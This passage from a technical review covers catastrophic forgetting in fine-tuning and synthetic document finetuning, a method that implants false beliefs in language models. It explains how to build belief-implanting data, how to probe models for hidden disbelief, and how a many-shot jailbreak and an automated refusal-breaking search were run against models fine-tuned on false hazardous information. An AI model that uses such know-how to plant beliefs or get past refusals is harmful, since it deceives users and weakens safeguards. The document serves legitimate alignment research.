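In this model, training attention alone was enough to learn the format, but learning the facts required training the feed-forward weights. The amount of new material learned seems to affect forgetting more than which weights store it. When the team trained only some of the feed-forward matrices, the model learned either 9 or 24 percent of the new facts, and held-out accuracy was 0.918 or 0.883, respectively. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, which the team prevented only by training a single attention matrix in each layer. Freezing weights protects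 old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it suits a trainer who wants to teach only a new format.

### Self-distillation against forgetting

To learn new facts and keep the old ones, Kaplan and colleagues add a distillation term to the SFT loss. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy as the teacher. Training then continues on all 16,000 facts. For an example with $n$ tokens, the loss is

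$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\mathrm{T}}_j/\tau)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\big)$$

where $z^{\mathrm{T}}_j$ and $z_j$ are the teacher's and the student's logits at position $j$. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.5, which makes the comparison concentrate on the most probable tokens. Unlike the teacher in Shenfeld's self-distillation method, this one has no example answer in its prompt and never changes, and both models process the same training text.

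The teacher gives the new facts low probability, so the two loss terms conflict on those examples. In the WHO question, with $\tau = 1$ for simplicity, the teacher might give 1948 a probability of 0.7, 1949 a probability of 0.2 and all other answers a combined 0.1. If the training answer is 1949, the total loss is smallest when the student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's and the target's, which is 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. The new answer becomes the most probable one, but the loss stops raising its probability at 0.60, whereas plain SFT would keep pushing it toward 1.

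With this loss, the small model answered 93.4% of the unknown facts correctly, compared with 94.6% with plain SFT. It kept a held-out accuracy of 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak, compared with 15 points below for plain SFT. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models ended at about 95%. Other remedies helped much less. The best LoRA run kept 83.4% of the held-out facts, and three kinds of weight penalty kept between 80% and 83%.

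The team also tried the method on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers in which facts are incidental. They trained the small model on 15,000 examples and tested it on 229 facts that it had known well. The highest accuracy in any run was 86.9 percent. Accuracy at the end of training was 79.5 percent with plain SFT, 85.2 with self-distillation and 86.0 with attention-only training. A larger model compared the quality of the trained model's answers with that of reference answers. It preferred the trained model's answers in 50.5 percent of cases with plain SFT, 52.3 with self-distillation and 47.2 with attention-only training, up from 38.8 before training.

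The quality difference between plain SFT and self-distillation is about as large as the noise, since repeated scores of the untrained model ranged from 37.8 to 39.8. The factual result is clearer, but plain SFT itself reached the peak of 86.9 percent after three epochs. Stopping then would have preserved slightly more facts than either remedy did, although the quality score was best one epoch later.

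### Testing three explanations with invented places

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations of factual forgetting. The first is that SFT trains the model to answer every question, even when it lacks the knowledge. If so, the harm should be the same whatever the new facts are about. The second is that new facts compete with old ones for limited storage, in which case the harm should increase with the number of facts. The third is that new facts interfere with old ones whose subjects have similar internal representations, in which case the harm should occur mainly when the new subjects resemble old ones.

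To separate these, the team invented places and assigned each to a random real country. Some had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case. Training on a million facts about places with pieced-together names lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points for every number of facts tested.

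The identifiers matched the name-like places in number and question format, so neither copied behavior nor limited storage can explain much of the loss. The kind of answer also made little difference. When the team replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, the loss was still 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 for identifiers.

That last result seems to conflict with a hypothesis in *MixSD* (2026), which attributes forgetting to training on tokens that have low probability under the original model. Random labels are among the least probable targets a trainer could choose, yet pairing them with identifiers did little damage. *MixSD* defines forgetting more broadly, as a rise in the loss on text typical of the original model, so the hypothesis may still hold for other kinds of forgetting.

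Evidence from real facts gives some support to the interference explanation. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* examined questions that a model could answer before it was trained on unknown facts. Most of the old facts that the model forgot had gradients that pointed strongly against those of the new facts.

Changes inside Kaplan's model follow the same pattern. The team used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors, to measure how far the representations of held-out place names moved. They moved by about 5 percent in the first epoch in every condition. The movement later reached 11 percent with name-like places, but stayed near 5 percent with identifiers and when the team used self-distillation with name-like places.

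### A memory with overlapping keys

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues model the network's factual knowledge as a single matrix. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the model. Each answer $y$, such as Italy, has a vector $u_y$. Storing a fact adds the product of the two to the matrix, so that

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

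where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$ and $s_y(x)$ is the logit of answer $y$ when someone asks about $x$. If all keys were at right angles to one another, a question about Milan would retrieve only the fact about Milan. Keys of real places overlap, so each question also picks up traces of other facts.

Now train the model on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. The gradient with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the target, as in ordinary SFT. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the matrix by

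$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top, \qquad \bar{u}_j = \sum_y p_y(x_j)\,u_y$$

where $p_y(x_j)$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ before the step. For an old subject $x_h$, the logit of answer $y$ changes by

$$u_y^\top \Delta W\,k_{x_h} = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The term in the first pair of angle brackets depends on the answers. The term in the second is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, and it alone determines which old subjects the update affects.

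Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 that Bergadena is in Italy and 0.1 that it is in Greece, the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and $\eta = 1$. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" then raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.9 times the overlap and lowers its score for Italy by 0.5 times the overlap. Italy's lead over Greece for Milan therefore shrinks by 1.4 times the overlap, which is 0.99 at the average overlap for name-like places (0.71) and 0.63 at the average for identifiers (0.45).

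One step seldom changes the top answer. Over many new facts, the pushes toward different countries partly cancel, leaving a random disturbance whose variance grows with the accumulated overlap $S$, the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old subject. The model forgets the old fact when the disturbance exceeds its margin $m$, the lead of the right answer over the next one. With $d$ the length of the vectors, this gives

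$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is some decreasing function. Facts with a small margin should be lost first, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown questions. The model also offers a reason why distillation works better than a penalty on the weights. The damage appears in the logits of competing answers, and distillation holds those in place, while a weight penalty restrains helpful and harmful changes alike. In line with this, applying distillation only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing.

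To test the role of overlap in more detail, the team made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing either one or two tokens in the name-like places with tokens from identifiers. They measured each kind's average similarity to real cities before training, then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Measured loss (points) | Loss on a fitted bell curve |
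|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 | 2.1 (fitted) |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The losses come in the predicted order, which is all that Kaplan and colleagues claim, since they leave the form of $g$ open. From the first row to the last, similarity rises by a factor of 1.6 and the loss by a factor of 4.9. The last column is calculated by assuming that every old fact has the same margin and that $g$ is the tail of a bell curve, fitted to the first row. The predictions for the other rows are then roughly right.

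But the same curve predicts far too much forgetting for larger datasets. Going from 10,000 to a million facts multiplies $S$ by 100 and the typical disturbance by 10, so the curve predicts a loss of 42 points for identifiers, while the measured loss was at most 4. Choosing a different decreasing $g$ would not fix this. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so $S$ is at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places, while for a million identifiers it is at least $10^6 \times 0.45^2 = 202{,}500$. Any decreasing $g$ would therefore predict more forgetting from the million identifiers than from the 10,000 places, but the experiments found less.

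So the raw similarity cannot be the overlap that the formula needs. Part of it may be common to all names, and pushes along that part would largely cancel because the team spread the new facts evenly over the countries. The derivation also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, although country names repeat constantly in the experiments. It treats the keys as fixed, although the team's own measurements show them moving. The formula is a good guide to which new facts are riskier at a given dataset size, but it can't predict how many old facts will be lost.

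### Stored facts or attention?

An earlier study of learning dynamics also points to the feed-forward layers. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its progress then stalled while its attention learned to retrieve information from the name, and it learned facts about individuals only after that. When the team fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, and a toy network without attention showed the same collapse.

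In Kaplan's experiments, by contrast, held-out accuracy was highest just before the model learned the new facts. The training data may explain the difference, since half of Kaplan's examples were known facts and Zucchet's fine-tuning data contained only new people. Mixing in biographies of people the model already knew reduced the final loss in Zucchet's experiment but did not prevent the initial drop.

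Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, reach a different conclusion about attention. They also used invented biographies, with Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the main model. As the share of unknown facts in training rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name when answering, and its accuracy on known people fell. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage, as did putting known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20 percent of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy improved even on kinds of fact that the added examples did not cover. The speed and breadth of this recovery suggest that the stored facts were still in place and that part of the problem lies in how the model reads the question.

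The studies also disagree about what kind of similarity makes the damage spread. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts in one reasoning task and tested it on variants of the task. Performance fell by 17 to 19 percent on variants with similar wording, whether or not the meaning was the same, and by 6 to 7 percent on variants with different wording. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) attributes about 60 percent of the interference between related concepts to their relatedness, because that much remained when the facts shared no answer words. Kaplan's test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since a name like Bergadena resembles real names in its spelling and probably also in what the model takes it to be.

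### Are the forgotten facts gone?

As with the counting models, the old knowledge may still be in the weights. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports a small controlled experiment in which fine-tuning on new facts made recall of some old facts collapse and then return. The model never saw those old facts again, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. Recall of them then declined slowly as fine-tuning continued. Whether recall followed this pattern or declined steadily from the start depended on where the answers to the new facts lay relative to the old ones. This qualifies Kaplan's finding that answers matter little, which came from varying the type of answer and recording the largest fall.

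*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar gap between recalling and recognizing. After SFT on a specialist field, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 65 to 44 percent, while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. This is weaker evidence, because the benchmarks contain different questions and choosing from a list takes less knowledge than producing an answer. A better test would use the same questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form.

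Undoing some of the training also brings answers back. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for one epoch on facts it did not know. It scored 55.3 percent on test questions after training on 240 examples and 45.0 percent after training on 1,920. More than 70 percent of the change was in fewer than 1 percent of the weights. Resetting the most-changed 20 percent of the weights to their original values raised the lower score to 54.8 percent, but resetting 60 percent left the model able to answer almost nothing. This shows that much of the update was useless or harmful, but not that the fine-tuned model still held the lost facts, because the reset copies information from the original weights.

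### Training only on what the model knows

A trainer who doesn't need the new facts can remove them from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) calls this knowledge-aligned SFT and compares several versions. In the paper's own method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model splits each example answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

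The team applied Recall Rewrite to 3,468 example conversations for Qwen 3 4B, and 79 percent of the factual claims passed. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36 percent of the claims after standard SFT and 56 percent after Recall Rewrite. However, the model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 after standard SFT, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for creative writing. After UNIT, a milder filter that drops claims to which the model gives a low probability, Wikipedia supported 45 percent of the claims, and the number of supported claims was almost as high as after standard SFT.

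In a more controlled test, the team kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the share of factual claims that the model already knew.

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals (of 500) | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, 302, but only the one trained on no unknown claims learned to refuse often. The model trained with half its claims unknown did about as badly as the one trained with all of them unknown. This looks more like copied behavior than interference, though both explanations could be true. Kaplan's held-out questions concern facts the model knew well, while many of the requests here concern people it knew little about from the start. Becker and colleagues ran this test on only one small model and one dataset, and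 the answers with no known claims were also somewhat shorter.

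## Changing what a model believes with synthetic documents

In most of the experiments on unknown facts, a fact was one question with one short answer. Changing what a model knows about a subject also requires changing its responses in other contexts. If a trainer wants a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, the model should give that temperature in recipes as well as in quiz answers, use it when advising someone on running a bakery, and maintain the claim when a user objects. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) aims to do this by training the model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat the claim as true. It needs so many because models make poor use of a fact that appeared in only one form in their training data.

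### Facts learned in one form

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the statements always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others they always put the description first. According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a prompt reversed the order used in training, the correct completion was no more likely than a random one.

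The SFT loss explains why this can happen. Training on the sentence about Barrington raises the probability of the description given the name. The reversed question depends on the probability of the name given the description. Bayes' rule links the two:

$$p(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{p(\text{description} \mid \text{name})\;p(\text{name})}{p(\text{description})}$$

But a language model computes each conditional probability separately from its weights, and training does not force them to be consistent. In terms of Kaplan's memory matrix, training on the sentence stores the description under the name's key but nothing under the description's key.

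*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) finds that the training objective contributes to the reversal curse. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0 percent, while GLM, a model pretrained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80 percent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) change the data instead, training on every text both forward and backward while keeping names intact. They report far better performance on reversal tasks.

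Wording matters as well as order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one version, the models memorized it but could not answer questions about the person, even after SFT on questions about other people. They could answer when the training data included several versions with different wording and sentence order. Probes of the models' activations suggested that this was because models trained on varied biographies tied each fact to the person's name, while models trained on a single version tied it to all the preceding text.

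*A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) finds that training on structured lists of invented facts improved question answering the least, and that more varied documents worked better. *From Style to Facts* (2025) recommends turning training data into questions and answers, but finds that models are generally poor at using fine-tuned facts in multi-step reasoning, even when they can state them on request.

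### Fine-tuning or retrieval

A developer who only wants answers based on new information can more easily use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared this with further training on the same documents. Fine-tuning helped somewhat, but retrieval did consistently better, both on subjects covered in pretraining and on events after it. Training on many paraphrases of each text narrowed the gap.

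Mecklenburg and colleagues (2024) studied what the training data should contain, using GPT-4 and recent sports events. Generating more questions from the source text raised accuracy but covered some facts much better than others. Splitting the text into single facts and writing a fixed number of questions about each gave more even coverage. Fine-tuning still performed worse than retrieval. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) reports that distillation can do better than plain SFT at this task, which agrees with Shenfeld's results on the disasters of 2025.

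Retrieval has weaknesses too. *FineTuneBench* (2024) points out that models do not reliably follow supplied text, especially when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining, as it does when the goal is to replace a belief. Retrieval also leaves the old fact in the weights, so it is of little use to someone who wants to release a model without that fact.

### How SDF works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the method and test it on Anthropic's Claude models and several others. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, and leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. One of their claims is that cakes should go into an oven at 450°F (about 230°C) rather than the usual 350°F (about 175°C). The procedure has five steps:

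1. The researcher supplies a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, it includes other false tips, such as using frozen butter.
2. A language model condenses the description into a set of key facts.
3. For each key fact, the language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, and plans specific documents of each type.
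4. It writes several documents for each plan, then criticizes and revises each one to remove contradictions and leftover placeholders.
5. The researcher fine-tunes the target model on the documents as if they were pretraining text, so every token of a document is a target and there is no user or assistant.

The claim can also be true. Anthropic uses SDF as one of several steps in aligning Claude, training it on documents that agree with the constitution Anthropic wrote for it.

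Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents for one epoch, though their runs ranged from 10,000 to 80,000. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also used 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Writing them cost about 80 dollars with one small commercial model and 16 with another. Models began to answer in line with the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used 10,000 documents per fact for one epoch. By comparison, Kaplan's main training set taught or rehearsed 16,000 facts with one question each.

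The number of trainable weights matters less. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank-64 LoRA. Rank-1 LoRA did much worse after one epoch but implanted the claims strongly after ten.

Consistency and directness also matter more than realism. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, documents worked better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the claim clearly. Citing real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, advise generating about five documents first, reading them for mistakes and correcting the universe description before producing the rest.

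Varying the documents also helps, mainly by making the model better at applying the claim to related problems. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts were used to generate them. In the least varied set, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well as models trained on more varied documents, but were much worse at applying it to related problems. This fits the results of Allen-Zhu and Li, so a trainer who tests only direct questions will miss most of the benefit of varied documents.

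As a side effect, SDF makes the model bring up the implanted claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model could then mention the drug when a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. They reduced this effect by adding 40,000 ordinary web pages to the training data and starting each synthetic document with a short tag. They masked the tag in the loss, so the model did not learn to write it but could learn that documents about the claim follow it. The model still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

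### Testing the depth of a belief

A model might repeat that cakes bake at 450°F without using the figure anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure "belief depth", which covers generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (whether the model still holds to the claim under scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for known truths). They chose 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility.

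| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
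| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with two methods that take less compute. One was a system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weight matrices so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. AlphaEdit accepts only short statements of the form "the best temperature for baking cakes is 450°F", so they split each universe context into many of these.

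The tests of generality check whether a model applies an implanted claim without being asked about it directly. For the cake example, the tasks include writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, and roughly estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Slocum and colleagues explain that this budget depends on how long ovens last, and so on how hot they run. Models changed by SDF or by a system prompt usually gave answers consistent with the implanted claims, except in practical tasks involving egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and its edits could implant one consequence of a claim without giving the model a coherent understanding of the others.

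SDF models withstood argument better than prompted models did. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. In other tests, they asked the models to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models mostly kept to it and sometimes argued for it to the opposing model, citing details from the universe context. SDF models kept to egregious claims less reliably.

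Longer reasoning also did little to make the model reject implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one response about cakes, the model noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that this may show only that the model's training had not taught it to question what it already believed.

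A model can also act on a claim in one setting and reject it in another. After SDF on the inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the law to solve a physics problem. But when Wang and colleagues showed it descriptions of the false law and the real one and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes measurement as the core problem in this research, because models have many belief-like tendencies rather than definite beliefs that a single question could check. The scores of Slocum and colleagues also don't show how often a model hedged, because another language model judged the answers and the team discarded those the judge found ambiguous.

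### Two kinds of truth probe

The third part of belief depth looks inside the model. A truth probe is a linear probe like those used on the counting models. From the model's activations on a statement, written as a vector $h$, it computes

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training chooses the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the probe gives high values for true statements and low values for false ones.

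Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on 200 true and false general-knowledge questions, none of them about implanted claims. They applied it to pairs of conflicting statements, such as one giving 350°F and one giving 450°F. After SDF, the probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. But a system prompt changed the probe's results in much the same way, and prompted models abandoned their claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

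The adversarial probe is a harder test because its training data include implanted claims labeled with their real truth values. The team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and used another 20 that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on statements about 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The probe labeled most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It failed on all the false events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five before it.

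A toy example shows how the two probes can give different results. Two numbers describe each statement. The first is its position on the direction that separates everyday truths from everyday falsehoods, and the second measures some trace of SDF on a false claim. An everyday truth is $(1, 0)$, an everyday falsehood is $(-1, 0)$ and an implanted falsehood is $(1, 1)$. A probe trained on everyday statements uses only the first number, so it classifies the implanted falsehood as true. A probe also trained on other implanted falsehoods can use the first number minus twice the second. The scores are then 1, −1 and −1, so the probe classifies all three statements correctly.

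The trace might show only that the model had learned a statement from synthetic documents, so the team included implanted true facts. If all implanted statements had the same trace, implanted truths would also be at $(1, 1)$ and no linear probe could separate them from implanted falsehoods. When the team left out the implanted truths, the probe detected more of the false events before the cutoff, so SDF does leave some trace of this general kind.

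To find out what else the probe used, the team broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of many separate features. Some features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, some to hypothetical scenarios, and others to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than web text does, and the probe may have relied on this difference. The adversarial result therefore shows that the model's activations still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from truths, but not that the model disbelieves them.

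Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief more directly. They translated activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". The translations contained many such terms when the original model was given a false claim, but few when an SDF model was given the claim it had learned. This agrees with the ordinary probe. However, a search for a few words would miss subtler traces of disbelief.

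### Which implanted facts generalize

A claim's plausibility is the best-supported predictor of how well SDF works. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained about 60 percent of the variation in SDF's success across the 24 claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility on a scale of 1 to 10 predicted success less well. Larger models adopted the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

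*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports much narrower effects. It used SDF to implant claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behavior on practical tasks stayed the same. Fine-tuning on conversations that stated political opinions did change behavior on such tasks. The subject matter may explain part of the conflict with Slocum's results. A model can use a false baking temperature directly as a setting in the oven's code, but a claim about factory farming changes what a model does only when combined with a view about what matters.

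*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to measure the spread in two small Llama models. Its author used a language model to write statements that would become more likely if an implanted claim were true, and checked them by hand. One was that schools had updated their science curricula after the discovery of a dwarf planet. The table shows how much the probe's probability of truth changed after SDF.

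| Implanted claim | Claim itself, 3B | Related statements, 3B | Claim itself, 8B | Related statements, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tips for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, only the claim about mathematics clearly spread to related statements. In the smaller model, all three claims did, but its ratings of unrelated statements also changed. Each figure for related statements is an average over only 20 statements, so the differences between claims are uncertain.

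The same study found that SDF weakened the model's general distinction between true and false. In the larger model, the average gap between the probe's ratings of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral or truthful conversations did not change the gap, but training on mathematics problems, which contained no planted falsehoods, reduced it to 0.75. The falsehoods may therefore not be the whole cause.

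Sutradhar and Roger found related damage in models trained with SDF on a single false fact. The models became worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones, some of which the researchers had made up, such as the Ondari River. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within the noise, so a routine check of capabilities would have missed the problem.

In the same paper, Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in the prompt. At test time, they put a new false fact in the same place. They measured how often the model's answers to simple questions followed the new fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. This share rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent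 after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and under pressure the model stopped following them more easily than a model trained on the fact itself.

A model's existing knowledge affects what it can infer from a new fact. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned models on some of the places, presenting the words as the places' emblems in an invented novel and never mentioning continents. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can give the right word for Munich only by using its existing knowledge that both are in Europe.

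They compared success on such held-out subjects with how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the subject's representation before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for the original model's accuracy on the relation, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. So a model may recall a fact well and still be unable to build on it. The study measures a correlation and does not use SDF, but it extends Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about invented people to facts learned in ordinary pretraining.

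### False documents as a way to unlearn

When used for unlearning, SDF is counterfactual tuning that trains on whole false documents instead of short false answers. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false documents about four hazardous topics. The model still refused requests for help with these topics. The team then used a jailbreak with 400 examples of an assistant complying with requests, and the model complied but almost always gave the false information.

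Fine-tuning made the model less safe. An automated search for text that would break the model's refusals succeeded on the fine-tuned model but failed on the original. The answers it obtained were always the false ones. The model's score on a general test of refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Other capabilities stayed about the same, including college chemistry, which the team checked because two of the topics involved it.

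These results concern only what the model says, so they do not establish that the true information has left the weights. Wang and colleagues note that many unlearning methods fail when someone fine-tunes the model again. They also ask whether malicious users could find the errors by cross-checking several answers, and whether a model with access to tools could still help those users.

### The dispute over training on falsehoods

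Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected publicly when Wang and colleagues published their work. He argued that deliberately misleading models sets up an adversarial relationship, makes the models more paranoid and distressed, and produces brittle beliefs. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on both SDF papers, accepted the first two concerns for widely deployed models but not for models used only in research. He thought disclosing the practice would remove most of the harm. He compared this to a virology professor announcing on the first day that the course contains some false information, to hinder any student planning a bioweapon. He suggested that most people would not then distrust the professor on other matters.

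Kulveit found disclosure less reassuring. He replied that pretraining data inevitably contain lies and propaganda, but trainers curate fine-tuning data to guide the model, so fine-tuning is close to direct instruction. If trainers admit that they sometimes lie in that data, he argued, a model has reason to distrust everything it learns from them. He also doubted that separating research from deployment would work, since a deployed model may suspect that it is being tested. Marks conceded that he was uncertain about this. Trust matters to both of them because people may one day want to make agreements with AI systems, which would require the systems to believe what people tell them.

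Wang and colleagues advise caution in using SDF outside research. They note that current models often express discomfort about being taught false information, and that routine use of SDF could weaken models' trust in people. They recommend that a developer who uses SDF on a deployed model tell the model that it has done so, though not necessarily which claims are false, and announce the decision publicly.

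The disagreement about brittleness is easier to test. Kulveit compared the models to party members in Soviet Russia, who could repeat what *Pravda* printed without believing it. He suggested that a model may already register whether a document sounds synthetic, and could then recognize the lies by reflecting. Marks answered that SDF trains on documents, not on the chatbot's own answers, so the model isn't just rehearsing what to say. He said the models still gave the implanted answers even when they were told about the technique and asked for the truth. He considered brittleness an empirical question that could go either way.

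Later results from Slocum and colleagues mostly support Marks's view for the models they tested. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to instill a falsehood. This weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a description of SDF did not weaken its belief in the implanted claims. But when they trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a claim was true, it did not carry the claim over to ordinary conversations. A model that treated its training as role-play could therefore avoid adopting the implanted beliefs, which is close to what Kulveit feared. The adversarial probes also partly support his suspicion, since most implanted falsehoods remained distinguishable inside the model.

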